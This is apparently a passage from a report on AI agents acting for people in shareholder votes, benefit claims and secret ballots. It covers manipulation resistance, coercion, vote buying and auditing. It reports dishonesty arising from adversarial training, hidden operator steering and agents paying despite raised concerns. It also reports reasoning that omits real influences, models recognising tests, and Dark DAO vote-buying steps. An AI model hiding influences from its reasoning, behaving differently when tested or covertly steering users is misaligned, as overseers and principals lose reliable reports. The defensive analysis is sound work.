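Anthropic found a related trade-off when training its own models, according to the system card that Li and Shi cite. Training Claude Opus 4.7 to withstand adversarial agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also "more susceptible to scammers".

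### Loyal Agents: training against an opponent

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, obtained a better result with a different training method. They wrote 10,298 cases, about two-thirds of which test whether an agent keeps private information from someone who could exploit it. Many of these involve gatekeeping institutions, such as employers, visa authorities and benefits offices. The agent has to supply the facts that the application needs, but withhold others that might count against the applicant, such as a health condition. Training on these cases works as follows:

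1. The model writes eight replies to the same message.
2. Another model plays the institution or negotiator. Without seeing the private facts, it lists what it can infer from each reply and writes a response.
3. A judge model scores how well the reply served the principal (U) and how much private information the opponent recovered (L), both from 0 to 1. The reward is U − 0.5L.
4. The training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely in future.

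The remaining cases test whether manipulative material, such as fake reviews, invented expert endorsements and false urgency, changes a decision about, for example, an investment, a purchase or a news story. The researchers first determine the correct decision from genuine evidence alone, then add the manipulation. The reward is −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F, where D is 1 for the correct decision and 0 otherwise, and F measures how well genuine evidence supports the stated reasons. A correct decision with unsupported reasons earns 0.5, and a wrong decision earns at most −0.5.

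| Model | Private information leaked | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before → after training | 57.7% → 19.0% | 53.7% → 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.6% → 71.3% |
| Marin 8B, before → after | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.6% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without this training | 11.3% | 87.9% |

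Even Opus 4.8 made the wrong decision in 12% of the manipulated cases. The model might have made some of these errors without the manipulation, and the scores do not separate those from the errors that the manipulation caused. The answer scored as correct was also sometimes debatable. Three human reviewers all agreed on whether it was right in only 85% of the 60 cases they checked.

The trained Qwen model also did better on the main part of PrincipalBench, where its harm rate fell from 41.7% to 12.0%. Leaks and refusals both fell, which counts against Li and Shi's view that the trade-off between them is a structural limit. But nearly all the improvement came from fewer wrongful refusals, which fell from 45 to 12 in 108 conversations, while leaks fell only from 13 to 11.

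Training an agent to withhold information creates a legal risk in Case B, the tax and benefit claims. Huang and colleagues did not include facts that applicants must legally disclose, such as earlier visa refusals. An agent trained this way might omit something a claimant has to declare, and the office could treat the omission as fraud. The mandate should list the facts that the agent must always disclose.

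### Payments to the operator

A model that resists outside pressure can still serve an operator with a conflict of interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent with secret instructions to favour certain sellers even when others charge less. The user gets an acceptable product and sees no harm, but the agent partly serves the company that deployed it. The operator of a voting agent would have a similar conflict if it sold services to the companies holding the votes. The operator of a tax agent would have one if it took a share of each refund, because it would gain from inflated claims while the taxpayer risked the penalty.

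Such steering can be strong and hard to notice. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) cites experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books and a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. People chose sponsored titles 61.2% of the time through an AI interface, compared with 22.4% through ordinary search, and most did not detect the steering.

According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if it causes no harm. On that view, an operator could not excuse a hidden commission by showing that it changed no votes. But Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) finds that developers and deployers are not currently required to disclose such conflicts and have no standard way to do so. A principal cannot rely on ordinary contracts either. None of the consumer terms surveyed in the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable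 Contractual Loyalty* (2026) expressly accept a duty of loyalty.

The operator should disclose conflicts of interest, because an agent can disclose only the payments it has information about. An operator could leave a commission out of the agent's instructions while choosing a model or data source that favours the payer. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) instead proposes that the agent make the disclosure.

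### A paired test

A tester can check whether an offer changes an agent's decision by giving the agent the same case with and without the offer. Liu did this for travel assistants that earn commissions. Simulated travellers judged 143 trips twice, once after a message from an assistant that knew about its commission and once after a plain factual description. With one model playing the travellers, acceptance was 7.7 percentage points higher after the assistant's message. In a larger run of 270 pairs with another model, the traveller accepted the trip only after the assistant's message in eight pairs, and only after the plain description in none.

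Liu deliberately chose borderline cases, so the effect on all bookings would probably be smaller. The factual description also contained no sales language, so the difference may partly reflect ordinary persuasion that has nothing to do with the commission. A test of a voting or claims agent can avoid this second problem by adding another version:

1. Choose real decisions of the kind the mandate covers, some clear and some finely balanced. Use the agent's actual model, instructions and tools.
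2. Prepare three versions of each document: the original, one with the offer, and one with a harmless passage of the same length in the same place.
3. Run every version many times, each in a fresh session so that the agent cannot remember earlier runs.
4. Count the flips, meaning decisions that change in the direction the offer seeks, and the changes in the opposite direction. Record abstentions and whether the agent told the principal about the offer.
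5. Repeat the test with different recipients, amounts and wordings, including offers for voting no.

To test whether a commission sways the agent, the operator runs it with and without the payment in its instructions. An outside auditor who cannot change the instructions can replace the name of a company that pays the operator with that of one that does not, keeping the rest of the proposal the same.

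#### How many trials are enough

If an offer flips a decision with probability p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials, this falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. A tester who sees no flips can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but only for the kind of offer and decision tested. A test with $5 offers does not show how the agent responds to $500 offers. Running one proposal 300 times measures the rate for that proposal only, so the trials should use 300 different decisions.

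This calculation works only when the agent otherwise decides consistently. For close decisions, the tester must compare the share of yes votes with and without the offer, as in the rewording test, which takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 14%, the tester needs about 1,000 runs of each version.

### What a bribe would cost

Suppose 10,000 agents read a public offer of $5 for a yes vote, and 4% of them switch to yes because of it. The briber gains 400 votes for $2,000 without contacting any voters. If those agents would otherwise have voted no, the margin moves by 800. A test with 20 trials would miss this 4% switch rate 44% of the time, while one with 300 would almost certainly detect it.

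The total is $2,000 only if the briber pays just for changed votes. If another 5,000 agents would have voted yes anyway and also claimed the credit, the total would be $27,000, or about $68 for each vote gained. But a dishonest briber could promise the credit and pay nothing. The briber can check who voted yes if votes are public, as in many DAOs, but a secret ballot makes this harder.

A public offer is also easy to expose, because one agent that reports it can alert everyone. But agents that share a model may all fail to report the same offer, so the operator cannot assume that at least one of the 10,000 will report it.

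### Requirements for offers, payments and refusals

The agent must tell the principal about any offer tied to a decision, quote it exactly, and wait for an answer before accepting. Software outside the model should block acceptance until the principal has answered, because an agent can notice a problem and still proceed. In *ScamWorld* (2026), a test of web agents against online fraud, agents that had raised a concern still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment cases. One decided to pay a 200-rouble fee to release a 100-rouble withdrawal.

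The operator must disclose every payment or business relationship that could benefit from the agent's decisions, both before the principal signs the mandate and whenever such a payment or relationship changes. The operator should name the payer and the decisions affected, since a shareholder could not work out which votes to check from a general statement that the operator "may receive commissions."

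Test reports must count wrongful refusals to vote as failures, along with votes changed by bribes or pressure. Otherwise, an agent could pass by abstaining whenever a document mentions money. Opponents of a proposal could then plant a crude bribe in its favour to make agents that would have voted yes abstain. If an agent asks its principal about an offer and gets no answer before voting closes, it should treat the offer as refused and vote as it would have if no offer had been made.

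## Protecting the person from coercion and vote buying

Someone who wants to control a vote or a claim can put pressure on the agent's principal instead of attacking the agent. An employer might ask staff to show how they have instructed their voting agents. A husband might install the agent that handles his wife's benefits and keep the password. A buyer might pay to use a voting credential until the polls close. In each case the agent works as configured, so defences against hostile text and bribes in documents don't help.

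### Why an agent's records prove so much

A paper receipt can prove one choice, but an agent's records may hold the principal's instructions in their own words, the reasons for each decision, the vote as submitted and the receiving body's acknowledgement. A coercer with access to the agent can also question it, for example about how it would vote next month or what the principal has said about the union.

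A copied transcript is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can have a language model write a false one. A careful coercer will therefore ask to see the history in the provider's own app, or log in to the person's account. Signed records, which a principal needs in a dispute, leave the coercer no doubt that the history is authentic.

### What a system has to guarantee

Receipt-freeness is the property that a voter cannot prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to. It protects against simple vote buying, because the voter can take the money and vote as they like. In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson described three attacks that it does not stop:

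- **Randomisation:** the coercer orders the voter to submit a random ballot. Nobody learns the choice, but the voter's own preference no longer counts. This is useful in a district that favours the other side.
- **Forced abstention:** the coercer orders the voter not to vote, and checks the list of those who did.
- **Simulation:** the coercer takes the voter's secret key and votes in their place.

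Agents make simulation very easy, since a coercer needs only the login.

Coercion resistance is the stronger property that a person can disobey a coercer who gives orders and demands proof, without the coercer being able to tell. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt gave it a general definition, which Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, apply to a recent voting system. A voter who obeys follows a "dummy strategy" and does whatever the coercer orders. The system is δ-coercion-resistant if there is a counter-strategy that meets two conditions, whatever the coercer tries:

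1. A voter who follows it achieves their own aim, such as having their real choice counted, with overwhelming probability.
2. The coercer's chance of telling the counter-strategy from obedience is at most δ.

Qiao and colleagues test the second condition with a game. A coin toss decides whether the voter obeys or evades, and the coercer guesses which. A δ of 0.5 means the coercer does no better than chance, and a δ of 1 means the voter has no protection.

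Even a perfect system cannot always reach 0.5, because the published result gives something away. Suppose a coercer orders one person to abstain, each of the n other voters votes with probability one half, and the authority publishes only the turnout. For even n, the coercer's best guess is right with probability

½ + ½ × C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n voters. This comes to 62% with 10 other voters, 54% with 100 and 50.4% with 10,000. A small DAO committee therefore cannot offer its members much protection, however good its software. Votes weighted by tokens can reveal more, because a holding of an unusual size may show up in the total.

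A supplier's claim that its system is "coercion-resistant" needs checking against a stated definition. Haines and Smyth (2019), in *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance*, examined four formal definitions and found all but one unsuitable.

### Fake credentials

The best-known counter-strategy is to give the coercer a credential that looks real but does not count. The scheme that Juels and colleagues proposed works like this:

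1. At registration, the authority gives each voter a secret random number, the credential, by post or in person. It publishes an encrypted copy next to the voter's name.
2. A voter under pressure makes up another random number and hands that over. The coercer has no way to test it.
3. The coercer votes with the fake credential, or watches the voter do so. The system accepts the ballot as usual.
4. In private, the voter casts another ballot with the real credential, over a connection that hides who is voting.
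5. After voting closes, the counting authorities shuffle the encrypted ballots. They compare the credential in each one with the published list without decrypting either, and discard ballots that match no entry.

Nobody learns whose ballots the authorities discarded, but the coercer sees how many they discarded. The authorities or other voters therefore have to add some invalid ballots, so that this number doesn't reveal whether a coerced voter's ballot was discarded.

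The scheme assumes that the coercer does not interfere with registration, watch the voter continuously or monitor the voter's hard drive. Agents make these assumptions harder to satisfy, because an agent's memory is a record much like that hard drive, and a coercer with access to the provider account can monitor it from anywhere.

If the agent holds the real credential, anyone who takes over the agent has it too, but if only the voter holds it, the agent cannot cast the vote that counts.

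Juels and colleagues leave out write-in candidates because a coercer could order someone to write in a particular string of random characters, then look for it in the published results. If an agent publishes its reasons for a vote, a coercer could demand that the string appear there instead. An agent casting a secret ballot must therefore not publish any free text with it.

### Re-voting and the last minute before the deadline

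Re-voting, a safeguard used in Estonia, is easier to use. A person can vote online more than once, and only the last online ballot counts. This protection fails if the coercer stays with the person until voting closes or takes their identity card.

In 2024, Giustolisi and colleagues proposed Loki, a re-voting system meant to work even against last-minute coercion. A voting server keeps a public record of each voter's encrypted ballots and adds dummy ballots to hide how often the person voted. Every ballot contains an encrypted list of the voter's earlier free ballots. The server accepts a new ballot if its list is right. Otherwise, it treats the ballot as coerced and repeats the last free ballot instead. The voter can therefore vote in private first, then give the coercer a false list.

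Qiao and colleagues found that a coercer can often guess the list. If the record contains two ballots and the voter has voted at most once, only three lists are possible: neither ballot, the first or the second. The coercer can cast one ballot for each list. The researchers calculated the coercer's success rate with data from Estonia's 2021 local elections, in which about 95% of online voters voted only once. They assumed that the server adds ballots at the same rate as voters do, as Loki's designers recommend.

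| Ballots the coercer has time to cast | Minimum chance of controlling the vote |
|---|---|
| Three or more | 80.53% |
| Two | 53.69% |
| One | 26.84% |

A successful guess also locks the voter out. The server treats the coercer's ballot as freely cast, so it rejects the voter's later ballots because their lists omit that ballot. A second attack enforces abstention. If a voter's record ends with only one ballot, the server must have added it, so the coercer knows that the voter obeyed.

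The original analysis missed the guessing attack partly because Loki's designers had written their own definition of coercion resistance, in which they assumed that the server would recognise every ballot cast by a coercer.

Other re-voting systems face the same problem. Qiao and colleagues proved that systems in which the last valid ballot counts cannot stop last-minute coercion unless the voter and the authority have agreed on a secret beforehand. The proof has further conditions, which the researchers believe all known designs meet. Without a secret, the coercer can do anything the voter can, so the coercer votes last if a new ballot easily replaces an old one and first if replacing a ballot is hard.

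The repaired version, CR-Loki, brings back a random credential issued at registration, so voters again have to store and hide a secret. The server adds a ballot to every voter's record at each time step, and voters must trust it more because it sees the credentials unencrypted. The design also assumes that voters cannot give away their ability to sign in, but people do this when they authorise an agent.

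### Three defences for agents

A **decoy agent** is the equivalent of a fake credential. The principal shows the coercer an agent with a fake credential and instructions the coercer would approve of, then votes separately. This works only if the receiving body appears to accept the decoy's votes but leaves them out of the count. The decoy must also not reveal the deception if the coercer questions it, so it must have no access to the principal's real instructions, email or past conversations.

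A **private override in person** lets the principal cancel the agent's vote at a polling station or office. The override does not pass through the agent, so the agent's records still show the vote the coercer wanted. The override should stay available after online voting closes, so that the coercer cannot replace it with another online vote. The coercer can still prevent it by keeping the person at home or holding on to their identity card, and a public list of visitors would reveal it.

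**Sealed instructions** stay encrypted until the decision is due. The closest published design is in *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026). It covers votes that people may delegate, and Li and Pournaras say it works for both human and machine delegates. Each voter encrypts a ranked list of delegates and a fallback ballot, then posts the result on a public ledger. A committee holds shares of the keys and releases them after voting ends.

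A coercer can dictate a choice and demand the random numbers used to encrypt it, which prove what the encrypted entry contains. The voter can hand them over and then post a new entry with their real choice. Only the latest entry counts, and until the reveal the coercer cannot tell whether the new entry contains the dictated choice or a different one.

A coercer who orders the voter to post exactly once would notice the second entry. Li and Pournaras suggest that everyone's software should post a fresh encryption on a fixed schedule, which is an easy job for an agent. They list other attacks that their design does not stop:

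- The coercer has the voter post the dictated choice just before the deadline and checks that nothing follows.
- The coercer forbids the voter to post at all, which anyone can check on the ledger.
- The coercer steals the signing credential and votes in the person's place.
- The coercer notices that a new entry appeared soon after a visit to the voter.
- The coercer waits for the reveal, when every choice becomes public under the voter's pseudonym.

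The last of these rules the design out for secret ballots. Li and Pournaras recommend it for settings that already accept publishing votes afterwards.

The table tests each defence against a coercer who controls the principal's device or their account with the provider.

| Defence | Coercer controls the device | Coercer controls the provider account |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy agent | Fails if the principal uses the same device for the real vote | Fails if the history or the bill shows a second agent |
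| Private override in person | Works if the principal can get there unobserved | Works on the same condition |
| Sealed instructions | Fails, because the coercer can read them as the principal types | Fails if the account keeps a readable copy or lets the coercer replace them |

Only the in-person override withstands both kinds of control, because it doesn't involve the agent. The decoy would work if the person had a hidden second device with a separate account, but people who live with the person threatening them may find it hard to keep such a device secret.

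### What an agent's behaviour gives away

Hiding the instructions may not be enough, because an observer can infer them from what the agent does. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an AI agent shopped for headphones on behalf of a described customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. The researchers had assigned each of the six customers a maximum price between $50 and $500, but the descriptions contained no price limit. A second model played the seller, and a third read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

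| What the buyer's agent received | Rise in the estimate per $100 rise in the true maximum |
|---|---|
| A description of the customer | $100 |
| The same, with personal details deleted from the conversation before the estimate | $93 |
| A description without financial words | $85 |
| A dollar limit and an order to keep it secret | $21 |

The second row shows that an agent's questions can reveal its customer even with the customer's occupation, lifestyle and possessions removed from the transcript. Telling the agent to keep a number secret would not solve this, since it never had one. Alavi and Nozari instead suggest changes to the system around the agent, such as an intermediary that hides which customer the agent is acting for, though these would make the service less personal.

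Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so it may have recognised its own idea of how an audiophile shops, which would make its estimates more accurate than another observer's. The researchers also chose the "true" maximum prices, so the study does not show how well a seller could estimate a real customer's maximum.

The result matters most for agents that negotiate. A benefits office could study an agent's questions to estimate the smallest settlement the claimant would accept. A voting agent has less need to communicate with others. It can download the same documents in the same order for every principal, without sending anyone questions, so someone watching the connection would learn little about the instructions.

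### Renting out a vote

*On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), a Hacking Distributed post by Daian, Kell, Miers and Juels, gives three reasons why vote buying is usually unreliable: it is usually a crime, a secret ballot lets the seller cheat, and the buyer may never pay. On a blockchain with public votes, software can guarantee both the vote and the payment, and pseudonyms make prosecution harder.

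The researchers wrote a working vote-buying program for CarbonVote, a poll of people who held the cryptocurrency Ether. Holders deposit their coins in the program, which uses them to vote yes and then returns them with a share of the bribe. But anyone can see how many votes such a program has bought.

A hidden version uses secure hardware, which can prove to someone else what program it is running:

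1. The seller runs the buyer's wallet program on such hardware and keeps the voting key in it.
2. The hardware proves to the buyer that the wallet will vote as ordered. The wallet cannot hand over the seller's money, and the seller can leave at any time by giving up the payment.
3. When the vote opens, the wallet casts it and reports to the buyer.
4. The buyer's program also runs on secure hardware, which proves to the seller that it will pay.

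The post calls a vote-buying cartel of this kind a Dark DAO. Outsiders cannot tell how many votes it controls, and it can wait until it has enough before acting, so failed attempts can stay secret. People who would not otherwise vote are ideal sellers because they lose nothing they value. In 2018 the scheme faced obstacles, including hardware flaws and the need for a licence from Intel, but the researchers expected other chips to offer the same functions.

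Open vote markets already exist. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* names LobbyFi and Event Horizon among the main platforms. Li and Pournaras cite a 2025 news report that a user spent $10,000 to control $6.5 million in votes in Arbitrum, a large DAO.

Agents could make it easier to rent out a vote, because a well-written mandate can also set the terms of the rental. It can allow one vote, forbid payments, expire when voting closes and leave enforcement to software that the model cannot override. If the agent runs on secure hardware that proves to its principal which model it uses, the same proof can assure a buyer that the agent will vote as agreed.

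The proof covers only what the agent does. If the principal can secretly override the vote, the buyer can't know whether they are getting the vote they paid for. The authority must therefore ensure that voters can access their own credentials and that no rented program holds the only copy. Hacking Distributed suggests issuing keys on official hardware tokens, as some governments do, or using secure hardware that is guaranteed to show voters their keys. Letting voters cancel in person may still not be enough if the buyer demands a deposit first.

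A buyer may also prefer to bribe the operator, since bribing one operator could be cheaper than paying thousands of principals. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, propose measuring a DAO's decentralisation by how similar its participants' interests are across a set of proposals. Thousands of agents with the same default instructions might count as a single bloc under such a measure.

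Benefits can be bought as well as votes. Hacking Distributed describes a buyer who pays cash up front for a person's basic-income identity and collects the weekly payments for a year. A buyer could do the same with an agent that has authority over a benefits account, and people short of money would be the most likely to agree.

### What each case needs

**Case A, the shareholder vote**, needs little secrecy because the company may know how each holder voted and some investors publish their votes. Sealing votes until the meeting closes would still prevent buyers from paying for each vote as it comes in. Employees who own shares in their company need more protection. The employer should not run their voting agents, and whoever counts the votes should give management only the totals.

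**Case B, the tax or benefit claim**, needs protection from people close to the claimant. The danger is a partner who diverts the payments or an employer who makes someone drop a claim. Four measures would help:

- The office lets claimants see and cancel every active mandate by phone or in person, without telling the agent.
- It sends the same neutral acknowledgement for every filing and checks the mandate afterwards. An immediate rejection would tell the person controlling the agent that the claimant had cancelled it.
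- It confirms a new bank account or a withdrawn appeal with the claimant alone, and waits a few days before acting on it.
- The operator does not let the administrator of a family or company account read another adult's instructions or history.

None of these measures helps a claimant whose partner stops them from filing at all. All the office can do is accept late appeals from people who show that they were under pressure.

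**Case C, the secret ballot**, needs full coercion resistance, which no known agent design provides. Gat (2026), in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, would accept weaker protection, even in a polling booth. Gat argues that postal ballots and smartphones already let people prove how they voted, and mentions a former Israeli minister who told her husband to film himself voting and then posted the video. Gat also expects large-scale vote buying to become public, which would let the authorities respond.

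The first point is a fair warning against comparing agents with an ideal polling booth. The second is less convincing for agents, because a Dark DAO could buy votes at scale without revealing its size. A coercer who has to ask for videos must deal with voters one at a time, whereas one with access to an operator's records could check thousands at once. An agent can still help a voter study the candidates, as long as the voter marks the ballot alone and the agent never learns the choice.

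## Checking that the agent did what it was authorised to do

Measures that hide a vote from a coercer also make it harder for the voter to check. Election researchers have worked on this conflict for decades. Their main answer is end-to-end verifiability, the property that voters can check that the system cast, recorded and counted their votes correctly, without trusting its operators. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-end verifiability*, a guide for election officials, divide this into three checks:

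- **Cast as intended:** the voter gets convincing evidence that the encrypted vote matches their choice.
- **Recorded as cast:** the voter finds exactly that encrypted vote on a public list.
- **Counted as recorded:** anyone can verify a mathematical proof that the total includes every vote on the list, without learning how any individual voted.

If votes were public, an authority could publish every voter's name and vote. Voters could check their own entries, and anyone could count the votes. Secrecy makes it especially hard for voters to check their own votes, because nobody can tell which candidate an encrypted ballot is for by looking at it.

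### Benaloh's challenge

In the solution that Benaloh proposed in *Simple Verifiable Elections* (2006), voters test the encrypting device with ballots that they then discard. *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing* (Benaloh, 2007) sets out the procedure for a polling station:

1. The voter makes a choice and the device encrypts it. The device prints the encrypted vote, or a short fingerprint of it, where the voter cannot yet see it.
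2. The device asks whether to cast this ballot.
3. If the voter says yes, the device signs the encrypted vote and releases the printout as a receipt.
4. If the voter says no, the device also prints the choice and the random numbers it used. Anyone can repeat the encryption with them and compare the results. The voter discards this ballot and starts again.

The device has to commit itself before it learns whether the voter will cast the ballot or audit it, so a device that cheats often will probably cheat on a ballot that somebody audits. The printout stays hidden until the voter has chosen, because a coercer could otherwise order the voter to cast the ballot only if its code was odd, for example. Benaloh calculates that such orders can expose a disobedient voter at least a quarter of the time.

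*OpenVoting* (2019) points out that the challenge never tests the ballot the voter casts. It provides evidence about that ballot only if the device cannot predict which ballots the voter will audit. *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* (2023) treats the procedure as a game that the device wins if it alters the ballot the voter casts. A voter who always audits one ballot and casts the next would lose to a device that alters every second ballot.

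Agents need this procedure only in Case C, the secret ballot, because in the other cases the principal can get a readable copy of the real act.

### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, call a system software-independent if an unnoticed fault or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election outcome. A scanner that reads paper ballots qualifies, because a hand count would expose a wrong total. If officials can also correct a wrong outcome without repeating the election, the system is *strongly* software-independent.

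Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests testing this by imagining that you can secretly replace any of the software and asking whether you could then change the outcome without fear of detection.

Suppose an attacker replaces the model in a shareholder's voting agent. If the mandate is to vote against any pay package above $20 million, the shareholder can detect a wrong vote by comparing the company's pay filing with the company's record of the vote, and can usually correct it before voting closes. But if the mandate is to support climate protection, the attacker's model can vote either way on a borderline proposal, and no record will show that anything is wrong.

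Rivest leaves a similar problem out of the definition. Software could bias voters by displaying one candidate's name slightly brighter, but until the voter has chosen, there is no correct outcome to check the result against. When a principal gives an agent open discretion, the software makes the choice instead, so the result depends on the software no matter how good the records are.

### Four checks for an agent

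An agent puts extra steps between a person's intention and the official record, so it needs four checks:

| Check | Evidence | What the evidence can show |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate is what the person meant | The principal's signature on plainly worded rules, after seeing how they would have applied to past cases | The principal approved the rules, though perhaps without understanding them |
| The decision follows the mandate | A recalculation, if the mandate sets a fixed rule | Proof for a fixed rule, but none for an open-ended judgement |
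| The act filed is the decision made | A signed record of the decision, made before filing | Proof, if nobody can rewrite the record |
| The receiving body recorded the act | The body's signed receipt and a public log | Proof of what the body recorded |

For a vote, somebody must also check the count. The company can publish the recorded votes for anyone to add up, or publish encrypted votes with a proof of the total.

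The last two checks need only established tools. A digital signature shows which key signed a record and that the record hasn't changed since. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if the file changes. In a log where each entry contains the hash of the previous one, an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. An operator that regularly sends the latest hash to an outside body cannot later rewrite the log without detection.

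If hostile text had swayed the agent's decision before the agent signed it, the last two checks would still pass, and only the second check could reveal the problem.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) explains that secure hardware can attest to facts, such as which model ran, but cannot determine whether the result was harmful. Determining harm takes an audit or a court-like process, and the paper proposes letting people challenge and appeal the findings. Whether a vote for a merger served a shareholder's "long-term interests" is a similar question. The available substitutes for proof can help a human reviewer answer it, but each has a serious gap.

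### Partial substitutes for proof

#### Replaying the decision

An auditor can run the agent again on the same documents. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that models on a provider's shared servers can give varying answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A model running alone on a local machine, with a fixed starting value for its random numbers, repeated its decisions exactly. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites a test in which over 98% of the tokens matched when the settings stayed the same, but a single differing token could reverse a decision by changing "for" to "against".

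For this reason, *AGNT2* (2026), a design for markets in which AI agents hire one another, rules out re-running a language model as a way to prove its output wrong. Repeated replays are more informative than a single one. If the record shows a vote for a merger but the agent votes against it in all 20 replays, an auditor can be 95% confident that the agent votes for it less than 14% of the time, which would justify an investigation.

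A successful replay can also mislead, because hostile text that influenced the original decision will probably influence the replay. The auditor should repeat the run with any suspicious passages removed and see whether the decision changes.

Replays also depend on well-organised records. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a study of agents that develop trading strategies, an AI auditor searched the records of 44 runs:

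| Records the auditor received | Requested evidence found | Decisions reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| All files, linked and arranged by stage | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, unorganised | 43.2% | None |
| Final files only | 27.6% | None |

Because these reconstructions reused a proposal the model had saved, they tested the records and the surrounding rules, not whether the model would make the same proposal again.

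For a long task, the auditor also has to find the step where the decision went wrong. Shah's program reruns the agent from each step and looks for the last one at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome. It worked on artificial examples with known causes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of failed runs on which the best method found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

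#### Asking a second model

A second model can check the vote against the mandate and the documents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that runs the same case through several models and shows an engineer where they disagree, instead of averaging their answers.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same documents can mislead both. If each model misjudges 4% of votes and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one vote in 625. If their errors coincide, both could be wrong on nearly one in 25, and comparing their answers would not reveal it. Rivest doubted a similar proposal to run voting systems from different vendors side by side, partly because the result would still depend on software. The checking model should at least come from a different provider, and it should not see the agent's own argument,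 which might persuade it.

#### Reading the agent's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the most convenient evidence of why an agent voted as it did. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own account lowest of five kinds of evidence, below internal records, re-runs, inspection of the model and outside confirmation. Yet in the trading studies they reviewed, researchers most often recorded the agent's reasoning and least often collected outside records or re-ran the agent on identical inputs.

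In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about contested questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They put clues to the user's views in either the user's message or material returned by a tool, such as emails. When an answer matched those views, they checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them.

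All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue came through a tool, with a gap of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The study does not prove that the clue caused each answer, but its results are a bad sign for voting agents, which receive most of their material through tools.

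In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) found that a casual, irrelevant detail could shift a model's decision without appearing in its reasoning. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, which covers eleven leading models, Saffarini reports that inserting an error into the written reasoning left the answer unchanged in about a fifth of trials, so the reasoning did not drive the answer at all in those trials.

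Newer models may be harder to monitor this way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Google DeepMind has called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the model's reasoning remains legible.

An auditor can still test an agent's stated reason as a prediction. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factor that the model gave as decisive. If an agent says it opposed a pay package because of its size, the auditor can halve the sum and rerun the case. If the agent still votes against the package, its explanation was incomplete or false. If the vote changes, size mattered, but other factors may have too.

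#### Using cases with known answers

An auditor can mix real proposals with test cases whose answers follow from the mandate, such as a $25 million pay package when the limit is $20 million, and count the agent's errors on the tests. As in Benaloh's challenge, the agent has to sign its decision before anyone reveals that the case is a test. Software outside the agent must then stop the test vote from reaching the company.

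Rivest warned that malicious software in a voting machine might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A language model may also recognise a test, even without malicious code. In Gema and colleagues' experiment, signs of test awareness stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models, but reached 14.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.6% for Inkling when the user's message contained an explicit clue. These figures include only suspicions that the models wrote down.

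Tests that compare an agent's decisions with known correct answers also cover mainly clear cases. An agent that applies a pay limit perfectly may still be easy to sway when it has to make a decision about a merger.

### Do the objections to verifiable voting apply to agents?

The January 2026 statement published by Princeton CITP makes five objections to end-to-end verifiable internet voting. They apply in full to Case C, where the agent would be part of such a system, but some are much weaker in the other cases.

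**The checking app may give false results.** This risk affects anyone who checks by asking the agent or opening the operator's app. For elections, Benaloh and colleagues propose letting anyone write checking software and letting voters choose whose to use. One program is enough to expose an error if it gives evidence that others can confirm. More simply, a tax office can post a letter stating what it received, which malware on the claimant's phone cannot alter.

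**Secrecy conflicts with proof.** This is mainly a problem in Case C, though a receipt can help a coercer in the other cases too.

**The procedure confuses people.** According to the statement, the best known designs let voters check only votes they will discard, which most people find counterintuitive. *vVote* (2014), a system used in the Australian state of Victoria, did not use Benaloh's challenge, partly because the challenge depends on voters following a subtle random routine. Its designers also thought filling in a 30-candidate ballot more than once would take too long.

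A notice that reads "300 shares against the merger" is much easier to understand. It would also come closer to the standard Germany's constitutional court set in 2009, that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "without special expert knowledge", as Gat recounts. It is harder for the principal to decide whether the vote fits the mandate.

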